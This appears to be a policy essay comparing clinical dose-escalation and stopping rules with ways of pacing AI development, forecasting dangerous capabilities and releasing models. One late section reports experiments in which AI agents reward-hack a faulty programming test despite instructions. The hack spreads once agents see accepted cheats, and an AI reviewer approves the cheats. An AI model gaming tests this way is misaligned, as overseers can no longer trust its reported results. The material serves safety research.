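The forecasts also depend on how fast AI acquires research taste, the judgement to choose experiments well. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two parts of this judgement: choosing small experiments whose results hold at full scale, and choosing measurements that reflect real value. In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When Bodkin let the second part improve by only half a standard deviation, the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February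 2029. This 20-month shift is about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. Both versions of the model also assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress.

Critics who want a much greater slowdown see little value in a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if progress stopped during the waits, they would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, and Gould and Bostock's result of 37 days suggests that assuming no progress is also generous.

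He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. They therefore disagree mostly about whether Anthropic should be building these models at all, and a more accurate estimate of the delay wouldn't settle that. Lifland wants a longer wait, but thinks 14 days would have a real effect and would let Anthropic practise the method.

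### Watching the model or slowing the research

Amodei's waiting period is mainly a way to slow research, although it could also give people time to observe a new model. An observation window should last as long as the harms take to appear, so better monitoring can justify a shorter one. If the aim is to slow research, the wait should instead last as long as society needs to prepare, and it works even if nobody examines the model.

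Developers and governments that want to slow AI progress have other tools, such as delaying a training run. Anthropic is doing this for at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, which is 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for a very rapid acceleration of AI progress, by a year. Such a cap would slow development without providing information about how a new model behaves.

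In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They also describe a "freeze" as an alternative to a fixed lag, which would bar companies from doing AI research with any model above a chosen capability level. The freeze has no set end date, so companies could not start using a more capable model for this research just because enough time had passed.

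Anthropic's 14-day restriction could also serve as an observation window if the company decided beforehand which harms to look for and extended the restriction when it found one. At present it ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has found. Wang's version is closer to a clinical observation window because the wait is spent on safety testing. But nobody uses the model for ordinary work during the wait, so harms that arise only from such use would not appear until afterward.

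The nine-month lag, designed to slow research, could also provide the longest observation period. If staff and customers used a model for other work during those months, about 96% of problems that take a median of 60 days to surface would appear before the model began to help build its successor. Customers could use the model then only if the lag covered internal research but not public release. A lag that covered both, which Lifland and Dean call "uniform", would protect the public from a new model for longer, but it would leave the developer with nine months of test results and no ordinary users to learn from.

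## Forecasting the next model's risk before training it

An observation window opens only after a developer has trained a model. If the model then proves too dangerous to use, the developer has to guard something it could have chosen not to make. Developers could instead estimate the risk of a step before taking it. Since 1990, some cancer statisticians have used results at lower doses to estimate the toxicity of higher ones. AI companies do something similar but rougher when they forecast what a larger model will be able to do.

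### The continual reassessment method

*Continual reassessment method* (1990), which introduced the method, argues that the exact shape of the dose-toxicity curve matters little. Investigators need to find the dose with a chosen rate of toxicity, and until they find it, they should treat each patient at the current best estimate of that dose.

*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a trial of a leukaemia drug. The investigators planned five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day, and set a target rate of 33% for dose-limiting toxicity. Before treating anyone, they guessed that the rates at these doses would be 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%, based on experience in China with a non-synthetic form of the drug.

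Next comes a curve with one adjustable number. The trial's statisticians used a logistic curve, but a simpler one does the same job and is easier to calculate:

toxicity at a dose = (first guess for that dose)^a

If a is 1, the guesses were right. A higher value means the drug is safer than expected at every dose, and a lower value means it is more toxic.

| Dose (mg) | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
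| 0.5 | 0.3% | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| 5 | 11% | 33% | 57% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 71% |

Suppose these three curves are the only possibilities and start out equally likely. Three patients take 0.5 mg and none has a dose-limiting toxicity. The chance of that result is 99% if a is 2, 86% if a is 1 and 47% if a is 0.5. Multiplying each curve's starting probability by its chance and rescaling to a total of 100% gives new probabilities of 43%, 37% and 20%. The average estimated risk of toxicity at 5 mg falls from 34% to 28%, although nobody has taken that dose yet.

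The next cohort gets 5 mg, the dose whose estimate is nearest the target, since the estimate for 6 mg is 43%. Suppose the investigators prefer to try 3 mg first, and one patient in three has a dose-limiting toxicity. The weights become 12%, 51% and 37%. The estimate for 5 mg rises to 40%, still nearer to the 33% target than the 22% for 3 mg. The statisticians repeat the calculation after every cohort until the trial reaches its planned size or meets a condition for stopping early, such as a 90% chance that even the lowest dose is too toxic.

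The real trial went much the same way, except that its calculation recommended a twelvefold increase, to 6 mg, after only three patients had taken 0.5 mg without incident. It did so because it allowed for a far wider range of curves. The investigators weren't comfortable with that increase and gave the next three patients 3 mg. One of them had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the next cohort received 5 mg. Of the trial's 18 patients, 12 took 5 mg and four of those had a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators chose 5 mg as the maximum tolerated dose. Their final estimate of the risk of such a toxicity at 6 mg was 53%.

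Many trials now forbid skipping untested doses. This rule would have prevented both the jump to 6 mg and the investigators' compromise, which skipped 1 mg. The rule is crude, but it protects patients if the curve is wrong at doses nobody has tested.

### A cap on overshooting

Choosing the dose nearest the target treats a small overshoot and a small undershoot as equally bad. Most doctors would disagree. Escalation with overdose control starts from the same kind of curve but gives the next patient the dose that satisfies:

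P(dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, given the results so far) = α

The investigators choose the cap, α, in advance, often 25%. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* uses the example of a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, in which the next patient received the largest dose that kept the estimated chance of excessive toxicity below 25%.

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, explain that choosing a cap of α also means treating an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. That is three times as bad with a 25% cap and 19 times as bad with a 5% cap. The 5% cap seems a more natural starting point for an AI model that could harm people outside the experiment.

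Investigators often relax the cap towards 50% as evidence accumulates. If they do this on a fixed schedule, the dose can rise immediately after a patient has had a dose-limiting toxicity. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander propose relaxing the cap only after a patient has had no such toxicity. The same condition would suit a developer that expects to grow more confident in its forecasts, because otherwise the passage of time alone could justify a bigger step.

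### Scaling laws and smaller models

For AI, the best-established forecast is of training loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve such as:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and a are numbers that come from the fit. If a is 0.15, each fourfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above E. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 used a more detailed version, with N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of training data:

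L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

With this version a developer can compare ways of spending the same compute. Comparing models from different years also requires adjusting for better algorithms, which is the purpose of effective compute.

Scaling curves can predict a model's loss very accurately, even from models trained with far less compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But loss doesn't directly measure a model's potential for harm. A developer also has to predict success on specific tasks from loss or compute, and those predictions are less reliable.

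OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It worked with the logarithm of the success rate, which distinguishes one success in 10,000 tries from one in 1,000. On an ordinary graph, both look like zero. The prediction was close for most of the problems. OpenAI gave an example of another task on which larger models had done worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

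Both forecasts were about a model with little or no post-training. No formula for the gains from post-training is as well established as the one for loss.

### How accurate capability forecasts have been

Many forecasters extrapolate from past scores without using compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on its composite index, and used that rate to project a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. It called the forecast naive and warned that the trend might already have changed.

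Epoch AI publishes a trend line of this kind, with a margin of error, for its capabilities index. It fitted the line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. Earlier models, which did not reason at length before answering, had improved by 6 points a year.

The table compares this line and some others with what happened next. Only Epoch's current line was published as a forecast in this form. The others show what a person would have predicted by extending each trend.

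| Trend extended | To | Prediction | Result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, models before reasoning | December 2024 | 134 (90% interval 129 to 139) | 143, OpenAI's o1 | 8 points |
| Epoch's index, current line | 22 October 2026 | 167 (90% interval 164 to 173) | 169, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 2 points |
| Task length, doubling every 210 days | February 2026 | 4.2 hours | About 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 times |
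| Task length, doubling every 6 months | February 2026 | 4.6 hours | As above | 2.6 times |
| Task length, doubling every 135 days | February 2026 | 5.8 hours | As above | 2.1 times |

The scores for October 2026 come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They support the current line fairly well. The shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, which can change by about a point when Epoch updates the index.

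The older line badly underpredicted newer models. Epoch fitted it with hindsight, using models up to February 2025, and o1 still landed above its 90% interval. By August 2025, GPT-5 was almost 12 points above the line's projection, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Even afterwards, the change is hard to date exactly. Epoch's current analysis places it at the first reasoning models, in September 2024, but Epoch had earlier dated a 90% acceleration on the same index to April 2024.

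The task-length predictions all start from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives 210 days as the historical doubling time and 135 days as the doubling time for 2025. The six-month doubling time is from *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks would take people from the pattern of models' successes and failures, without timing anyone. The prediction from the fastest trend falls just inside METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, whose lower bound is 5.3 hours, and the other two predictions fall below it.

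Every prediction in the table was too low, but forecasters have also predicted too high. Greenblatt found the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought it could mean a task length of eight hours by August. The actual length was less than a third of that. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, whereas METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic was about double the earlier rate. A forecaster who lowered the 2026 estimate to correct for the first error would have made the second one worse.

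Gemini 4 Argon illustrates a different problem, that of deciding which past models to include in a forecast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the model scored above the trend on Google's internal index, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

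Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, almost exactly on Epoch's trend line for all companies as of 30 September, when Google released the model to its partners. But a line through two of Google's own earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, would have predicted about 161.5. If extra compute explains the gap, a forecast based on planned compute might have been closer than one based on dates, but only Google knew how much compute it planned to use.

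Forecasts made during a training run are not obviously better. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how a run's scores will develop. Across its sources, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a program built to extend learning curves all did no better than repeating the latest score. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of the run as well as the curve increased its error by 27%. Results varied a lot between sources, so a developer with a long record of similar runs might do better.

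### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has trained three models, each with four times the compute of the one before, and they scored 40, 50 and 60 on an index of dangerous ability. The developer has decided that a score of 80 would be too dangerous for its current safeguards. Scores have risen ten points with each fourfold increase in compute, so the forecast for the next model, trained with four times more compute again, is 70.

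The chance of reaching 80 depends on how wrong the forecast could be. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance is:

P(score above 80) = 1 − Φ((80 − forecast)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

| Step in compute | Forecast | Chance of crossing, σ = 5 | Chance of crossing, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 70 | 2.3% | 16% |
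| 16 times | 80 | 50% | 50% |

With a 5% cap and a central forecast of 70, the developer may take the fourfold step if its forecasts are usually accurate to within about five points, but not if they are usually accurate only to within about ten. It may not take the sixteenfold step however accurate its forecasts are, because the forecast for that step falls exactly on the threshold. The sixteenfold step would also skip an untested level, as the jump to 6 mg would have done.

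The developer can also calculate the largest step that the cap allows. The forecast has to be at least 1.645σ below 80. For σ = 5, that permits a forecast of up to 71.8, or about 5.1 times the compute of the last model. For σ = 10, it permits only 63.6, or about 1.6 times. Halving the forecast error therefore allows a much larger step, which gives a company in a hurry a legitimate reason to invest in forecasting but also an incentive to understate its error.

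### Too few models and no catastrophes

The three scores in the example lie exactly on a straight line, which implies a forecast error of zero. That estimate is not credible, because a line has two adjustable numbers and three points leave only one piece of information about how far scores scatter around it. A developer that estimated an error of five points from three scores should replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the error itself. The chance of crossing the threshold then rises from 2.3% to about 15%, well over the cap. With 13 models, as in Epoch's fit, it would be about 3.5%. Epoch uses the t distribution for its own intervals.

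Even that correction depends on the next model following the same trend as earlier ones. It would not have helped anyone relying on the old trend of 6 points a year when reasoning models arrived.

Some dangerous abilities also appear without any earlier rise in the score that a developer is tracking. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the Zero Energy range, and extrapolating from scores of zero would have predicted another zero, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded. A forecaster can do better by measuring the separate stages of an attack, where progress is visible earlier, and using those results to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole attack. This works only for attacks whose stages someone has thought of, because a model that finds a different route may not need to pass through them.

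A deeper difficulty is that the leukaemia investigators were counting the harm they wanted to limit. By the end they had treated 12 patients at the chosen dose and seen four toxicities. One common version of the continual reassessment method can't begin its calculations until at least one patient has had a dose-limiting toxicity and at least one hasn't. Investigators using it raise the dose in simple steps until the first toxicity occurs and only then fit the curve, which nobody could accept if the toxicity were a pandemic.

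Developers therefore forecast a score and treat it as a stand-in for harm. No data connect a score of 80 on the invented index to any number of deaths, so developers have to set the threshold by judgement, however carefully they forecast the score. Smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could help link scores to real damage, but they are few, and each had causes besides the model's ability.

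In a trial that uses the continual reassessment method, a wrong guess about the dose-toxicity curve matters less as the trial goes on, because the investigators keep treating patients near the target dose and learn the true toxicity rate there. AI developers lack this way of correcting a wrong guess, because they train one or two models at each level and hope never to collect much data at the threshold.

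### Who makes the forecast

In a drug trial, the people who supply the first guesses also help to decide what counts as a toxicity, and that decision can change the doses later patients receive. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, which Wheeler and colleagues also describe in their guide to the continual reassessment method, the 11th patient had severe weakness, which counted as a dose-limiting toxicity and lowered the next dose. After the 26th patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at 4,800 nanograms per kilogram, the safety review committee met and decided that the 11th patient's weakness should not have counted, because it had passed the same day.

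That change lowered the estimated toxicity at every dose. The committee then raised the dose to 5,600 nanograms for the 27th patient, immediately after a toxicity, which the principle of coherence forbids. The committee may have been right, since the trial ended with 5,600 as the maximum tolerated dose and an estimated toxicity rate of 16%, although the 95% interval after 37 patients still ran from 6% to 44%. But the decision shows that people using a formal method can still revise the evidence when it suits them.

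An AI developer has more freedom than that committee because it chooses the index, runs most of the tests, decides which past models belong to the trend and sets the threshold. Outsiders checking the forecast usually see only released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with one sudden jump at Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

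Anthropic makes forecasts of this kind, and it showed METR some about a future model. METR cautions that much of the material Anthropic redacted from the public assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

Drug regulators can reject a forecasting method. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) recount in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a plan to use escalation with overdose control in June 2012 and imposed a simpler design. Their simulations suggest that the regulator's choice was worse. Rogatko helped to invent the rejected method, so the comparison is not neutral, but an outside authority can make mistakes too.

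A less heavy-handed check comes from the planning of trials. Before the first patient, a team can list every combination of results that the next few cohorts might produce, together with the dose that would follow each one. Statisticians call these dose transition pathways, and use them to find out whether a design would do something foolish. A developer could give an outside evaluator a similar list before training. For the invented example, with an error of five points and a 5% cap, refitting the line after the fourfold step would give these decisions:

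| Score of the new model | Forecast for another fourfold step | Chance of crossing 80 | Next fourfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 2.3% | Allowed |
| 65 | 75 | 16% | Not allowed |
| 70 | 80 | 50% | Not allowed |
| 75 | 85 | 84% | Not allowed |

If the new model scores 70, as forecast, the developer can't take another step of the same size with its present safeguards. Both the developer and the evaluator would know this before the developer spends anything on the first step.

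## Raising several quantities at once

A forecast based on training compute covers only one quantity, but a developer may release a more capable model, give it new tools and open it to more customers in the same week. If something then goes wrong, nobody can easily tell which change to reverse. Cancer researchers have the same problem whenever they test two drugs together, and statisticians have developed trial designs for it.

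### Two drugs and no single dose

How well patients tolerate a drug alone is a poor guide to how well they will tolerate it in combination. One trial combined neratinib and everolimus, two cancer drugs that block growth signals. Earlier patients had tolerated up to 320 mg of neratinib alone, and 10 mg of everolimus alone had seemed acceptable. But when patients took 240 mg of neratinib with 10 mg of everolimus, two had dose-limiting toxicities. According to *Phase I trial of the combination of the pan-ErbB inhibitor neratinib*, the investigators had to settle on 240 mg of neratinib with 7.5 mg of everolimus.

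Investigators can't rank two combinations in advance when each contains more of a different drug, as in the two-drug example from Brock and colleagues. Statisticians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order. Any full ranking that agrees with the known part is a possible ordering, and the number of possible orderings grows very quickly as doses are added. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations*, count two for two drugs with two doses each, and 24,024 with four doses each.

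Such a trial may produce a boundary between tolerable and intolerable combinations. Gandhi, Bahleda and colleagues (2014), in *Phase I study of neratinib in combination with temsirolimus*, tested 12 of the 16 possible combinations of the two drugs in 60 patients. They found two maximum tolerated combinations: 200 mg of neratinib with 25 mg of temsirolimus, and 160 mg with 50 mg. Neither is the higher dose, because each has more of one drug and less of the other. According to *Two-dimensional calibration-free odds design for phase I drug-combination trials*, the trial also started with two combinations at once, giving one small group a little more neratinib and another a little more temsirolimus.

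### Learning the order during the trial

The partial order continual reassessment method extends the continual reassessment method to combinations. Chen and colleagues describe a two-stage version. In the first stage, patients receive combinations in a sequence the investigators fixed in advance, until someone has a dose-limiting toxicity. In the second, the statisticians fit a toxicity curve under each candidate ordering of the combinations and calculate how probable each ordering is, given the results so far. They adopt the most probable ordering, and the next cohort receives the combination whose estimated toxicity under it is nearest the target.

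An invented example shows how investigators can use results to choose between orderings. Suppose each drug has a low and a high dose, and the investigators don't know whether "high A, low B" or "low A, high B" is more toxic. They guess a toxicity rate of 15% for the less toxic combination and 30% for the more toxic one. Three patients take each combination, and the only toxicity is in one patient on high A. The chance of these results is 27% if "high A, low B" is the more toxic combination and 11% if "low A, high B" is. Starting from even odds, the probability that "high A, low B" is more toxic rises to 71%. With a 30% target, the next cohort would get that combination. The full method would also re-estimate the 15% and 30% rates.

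The method can use only the orderings on its list, which investigators have to keep short enough to check. Chen and colleagues point out that a commonly used set of six orderings can give particularly poor results when the right combination is in the middle of the grid.

### Searching a grid

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) has a two-drug version that needs no list of orderings. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2024) sets it up for a target toxicity rate of 30%. Investigators calculate the share of patients on the current combination who have had a dose-limiting toxicity. They raise one drug by one level if the share is 24.5% or less, lower one drug if it is above 35.9%, and otherwise repeat the combination. In a first cohort of three, they therefore raise a drug after no toxicities, repeat the combination after one,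 and lower a drug after two. Two toxicities in that cohort also rule out the combination, and every higher one, for the rest of the trial.

When the rule requires an increase, the investigators choose which drug's dose to raise by estimating which neighbouring combination is more likely to have a toxicity rate close to the target. If they have tried neither combination, they choose at random. They never raise both doses at once.

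A variant called the waterfall design finds the whole boundary of tolerable combinations. Investigators raise the dose of drug A while keeping drug B at its lowest dose, and if they reach the top dose of A, they hold it there and raise B. After finding the highest tolerable combination on that path, they move to the next lower dose of A and look for the highest dose of B that patients can tolerate with it, then repeat this for each remaining dose of A. An AI developer that treated models as drug A and permissions as drug B would finish with a permission limit for each model, which is much more useful than a single approved setting.

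Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs in simulated trials, each with 36 patients and nine combinations. The best design picked a combination at the target toxicity rate only 48% of the time on average. BOIN did so 40% of the time. The partial order method did so 32% of the time and recommended an overly toxic combination in 37% of trials. The waterfall design exposed the fewest patients to overly toxic combinations, about five per trial, but when every combination was too toxic, it was the most likely to recommend one anyway.

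### Dose as one dimension among several

Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, argues that investigators use early trials to look for a workable package, which he calls an intervention ensemble. The package includes the dose, the schedule, how doctors deliver the drug, the kind of patient, other treatments, and precautions such as heart monitoring. For example, the hepatitis C drug telaprevir reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood when they took it alone, but the virus soon came back in most of them. It became a successful treatment only in combination with two older drugs.

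Capability, permissions and number of users fit this scheme fairly well, and so do safeguards, which correspond to the heart monitoring. A developer that tests a model with a certain monitor running and shows it to be safe has shown that the combination is safe, but has learned much less about the model without the monitor.

Kimmelman also thinks that early trials should find the edges of the package, because doctors will otherwise not know how far they can depart from it. His example is a drug that protects the brain after a stroke. If nobody establishes how late it still works, later trials may include many patients who receive it too late to benefit. Finding an edge means giving some patients too little or too much of the drug, and he accepts that this can't be justified as treatment for them. He makes an exception where the danger rises so steeply beyond the edge that testing there would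 be unethical. Many dangerous combinations of AI capability and permissions probably fall under that exception, so a developer would have to look for the upper edge using simulated networks and copies of files.

### A grid of capability and permissions

Suppose a developer has three models of increasing capability and three sets of permissions, each of which includes the one before. Its customers now use the middle model with the middle set. The table compares every other combination with that one.

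| | Read files | Read and edit files | Read and edit files, run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Lower risk | Lower risk | Unknown |
| Current model | Lower risk | Present setting | Higher risk, allowed next |
| Newer model | Unknown | Higher risk, allowed next | Higher risk, not allowed next |

Under a rule against raising both at once, the developer can either give the current model permission to run code or introduce the newer model with the present permissions. Going from the top left corner to the bottom right takes four steps under this rule and two without it. With an observation window of 28 days per step, that is 112 days instead of 56, and the difference would matter to companies that release a new model every few months.

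Two of the designs that Barnett and colleagues tested also let investigators raise one drug while lowering the other. A similar approach is attractive for AI, where a developer could introduce a newer model with permission only to read files, then restore the other permissions one at a time. The developer can't be certain that the first step lowers the risk, however, because the risk of that combination of model and permissions is unknown.

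In this grid, 9 of the 36 pairs of settings (25%) have no known ranking. If the developer adds three levels for the number of agents running at once, there are 27 settings and 351 pairs, and 46% of the pairs have no known ranking.

The known rankings are less certain than in medicine. They hold only if a more capable model is at least as dangerous as a less capable one with the same permissions. That is a reasonable assumption for misuse, but a more capable model may misread fewer instructions and delete fewer files by accident. A developer might need one grid for misuse and another for accidents.

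### A danger that appears only in the corner

Two quantities interact when the effect of raising one depends on the level of the other. Take an invented case in which x is the level of capability and y the level of permissions, each from 0 to 2:

log-odds of harm = −6 + x + y + xy

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm in one use. The last term, xy, is the interaction. The table gives the risk in each cell, followed in brackets by the risk without the xy term where that differs.

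| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 1.8% |
| x = 1 | 0.67% | 4.7% (1.8%) | 27% (4.7%) |
| x = 2 | 1.8% | 27% (4.7%) | 88% (12%) |

A careful developer might test increasingly capable models with minimal permissions (the first column), then test its weakest model with increasingly wide permissions (the top row). It would never see a risk above 1.8%. If it assumed that the two effects add up on the log-odds scale, it would predict a risk of 12% for the bottom right corner, where the true figure is 88%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because xy is always zero along the top row and the first column, so the results there are the same whether or not there is an interaction.

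The rule against raising both at once helps here. A developer that has reached x = 2 with minimal permissions has to try y = 1 next, where the risk is 27%. The first three uses have a 61% chance of producing at least one harm, so the developer will probably get a warning before it reaches the corner, but only after someone has been hurt.

The middle cell is a better place to test for the interaction. In 200 runs there, the developer should expect nine or ten harms if the interaction exists and three or four if it doesn't. That difference is enough to raise serious suspicion, and the risk stays below 5% per run. If the runs take place in a sandbox, the harms need not reach anyone. Some model-based designs for two drugs also include an interaction term, but they can estimate it only if some patients receive raised doses of both.

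### Cheating in teams of agents

The best recent evidence of such an effect in AI concerns what agents see of one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

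Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Team size by itself had almost no effect. When the record was empty, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, and none of 155 in teams of seven.

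Showing a working cheat to lone agents modestly raised the number who cheated, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. So neither a large team nor seeing a cheat had much effect alone, but together they had a large one. These results don't cleanly estimate the interaction, because the experiments also differed in who wrote the cheat and in their instructions about which code would be accepted. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat.

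Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, where the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

The network figures probably overstate how much cheating spread from agent to agent. In the round when 11% cheated, at most six agents in each network could have seen the planted cheat, about 3% of the agents Vaid hadn't planted. Most of the early cheaters must have had another reason, and Vaid found that some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, and if the 2% figure includes them, it understates how often agents cheated unprompted on the first problem.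 The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence that cheating spreads.

A developer that tests agents one at a time would measure the 7% cheating rate and could reasonably expect about 18 cheats from 256 agents. That forecast fails once the agents can read each other's accepted work, so Vaid concludes that tests of frontier models should let agents see the graded work of others. The results also suggest that a developer can learn much of what a large team would do, without running one, by showing a single agent a planted record, since one accepted cheat was usually enough to change an agent's behavior and team size hardly mattered.

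Catching the cheats is not enough either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 copied it, even though nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but when it came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated.

These results all come from programming problems with a single faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one small OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So a developer can't assume that an interaction it measured in one model will be the same in the next.

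### How many quantities one release changes

AI releases in 2026 have usually changed several quantities at once. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra became available to paying ChatGPT users, in OpenAI's programming tool Codex and to outside developers on the same day. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, so a customer with a fixed budget could run more than three times as many such tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use and more work within the same usage limits. Capability and volume of use could therefore rise together even if OpenAI gained no new customers.

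Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came with new tools, new safeguards and a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model has already processed, which makes long-running agents cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that such packages could become the standard way to release a model. Adding safeguards at the same time is sensible because they should lower the risk, but it makes the result harder to interpret, since a month without incidents might mean that the model is harmless or that the safeguards are working.

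In June, Anthropic released one base model in two forms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 had conservative safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and went to a small group of partners. As with Gandhi's two combinations, nobody can say in advance which is the higher dose, because Fable 5 has more users but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions.

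A company could reply, often correctly, that an upgrade raises only capability for most of its customers, who already used the previous model with the same permissions. This exposes a weakness in the rule against raising two quantities at once, because the rule would allow the company to replace the old model for every customer on the same day, even if it had hundreds of millions of them. To prevent that, the company would need a further rule that each new model starts with fewer users than the last one had.

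## Pause commitments as stopping rules

Changing fewer things in each release makes the steps smaller, but at some point the right decision may be to stop. Drug investigators set the criteria for stopping in advance. Several AI companies have made a similar promise, usually to pause if a model becomes dangerous before they can make it safe. The best-known of these promises, Anthropic's, lasted less than two and a half years.

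### What makes a clinical stopping rule work

A good protocol defines a trigger clearly enough that two people reading the same results would agree on whether it has been met, and it states the action that follows. The investigators fix both before they see any data. Someone other than the drug's sponsor helps apply the rule, and everyone knows what has to happen before dosing can resume.

Fixing the stopping rule beforehand makes a large difference to how often investigators halt a harmful trial. Suppose a dose harms 30% of patients, and the investigators must halt if at least two of six patients are harmed. They will halt 58% of the time. If they explain away one harm after seeing it, they will halt only 26% of the time.

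Independence is a matter of degree. Even in the CC-3 trial, the sponsor has a say in the dose and the independent board can only advise. But the sponsor can't rewrite the protocol on its own, and in the European Union a sponsor that halts a trial over safety needs the authorities' approval to restart it.

### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, described if-then commitments in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay release or development until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because sceptics will expect it to require little more than some testing.

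In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects that, in practice, this would mean pausing development when a model shows signs of approaching the tripwire.

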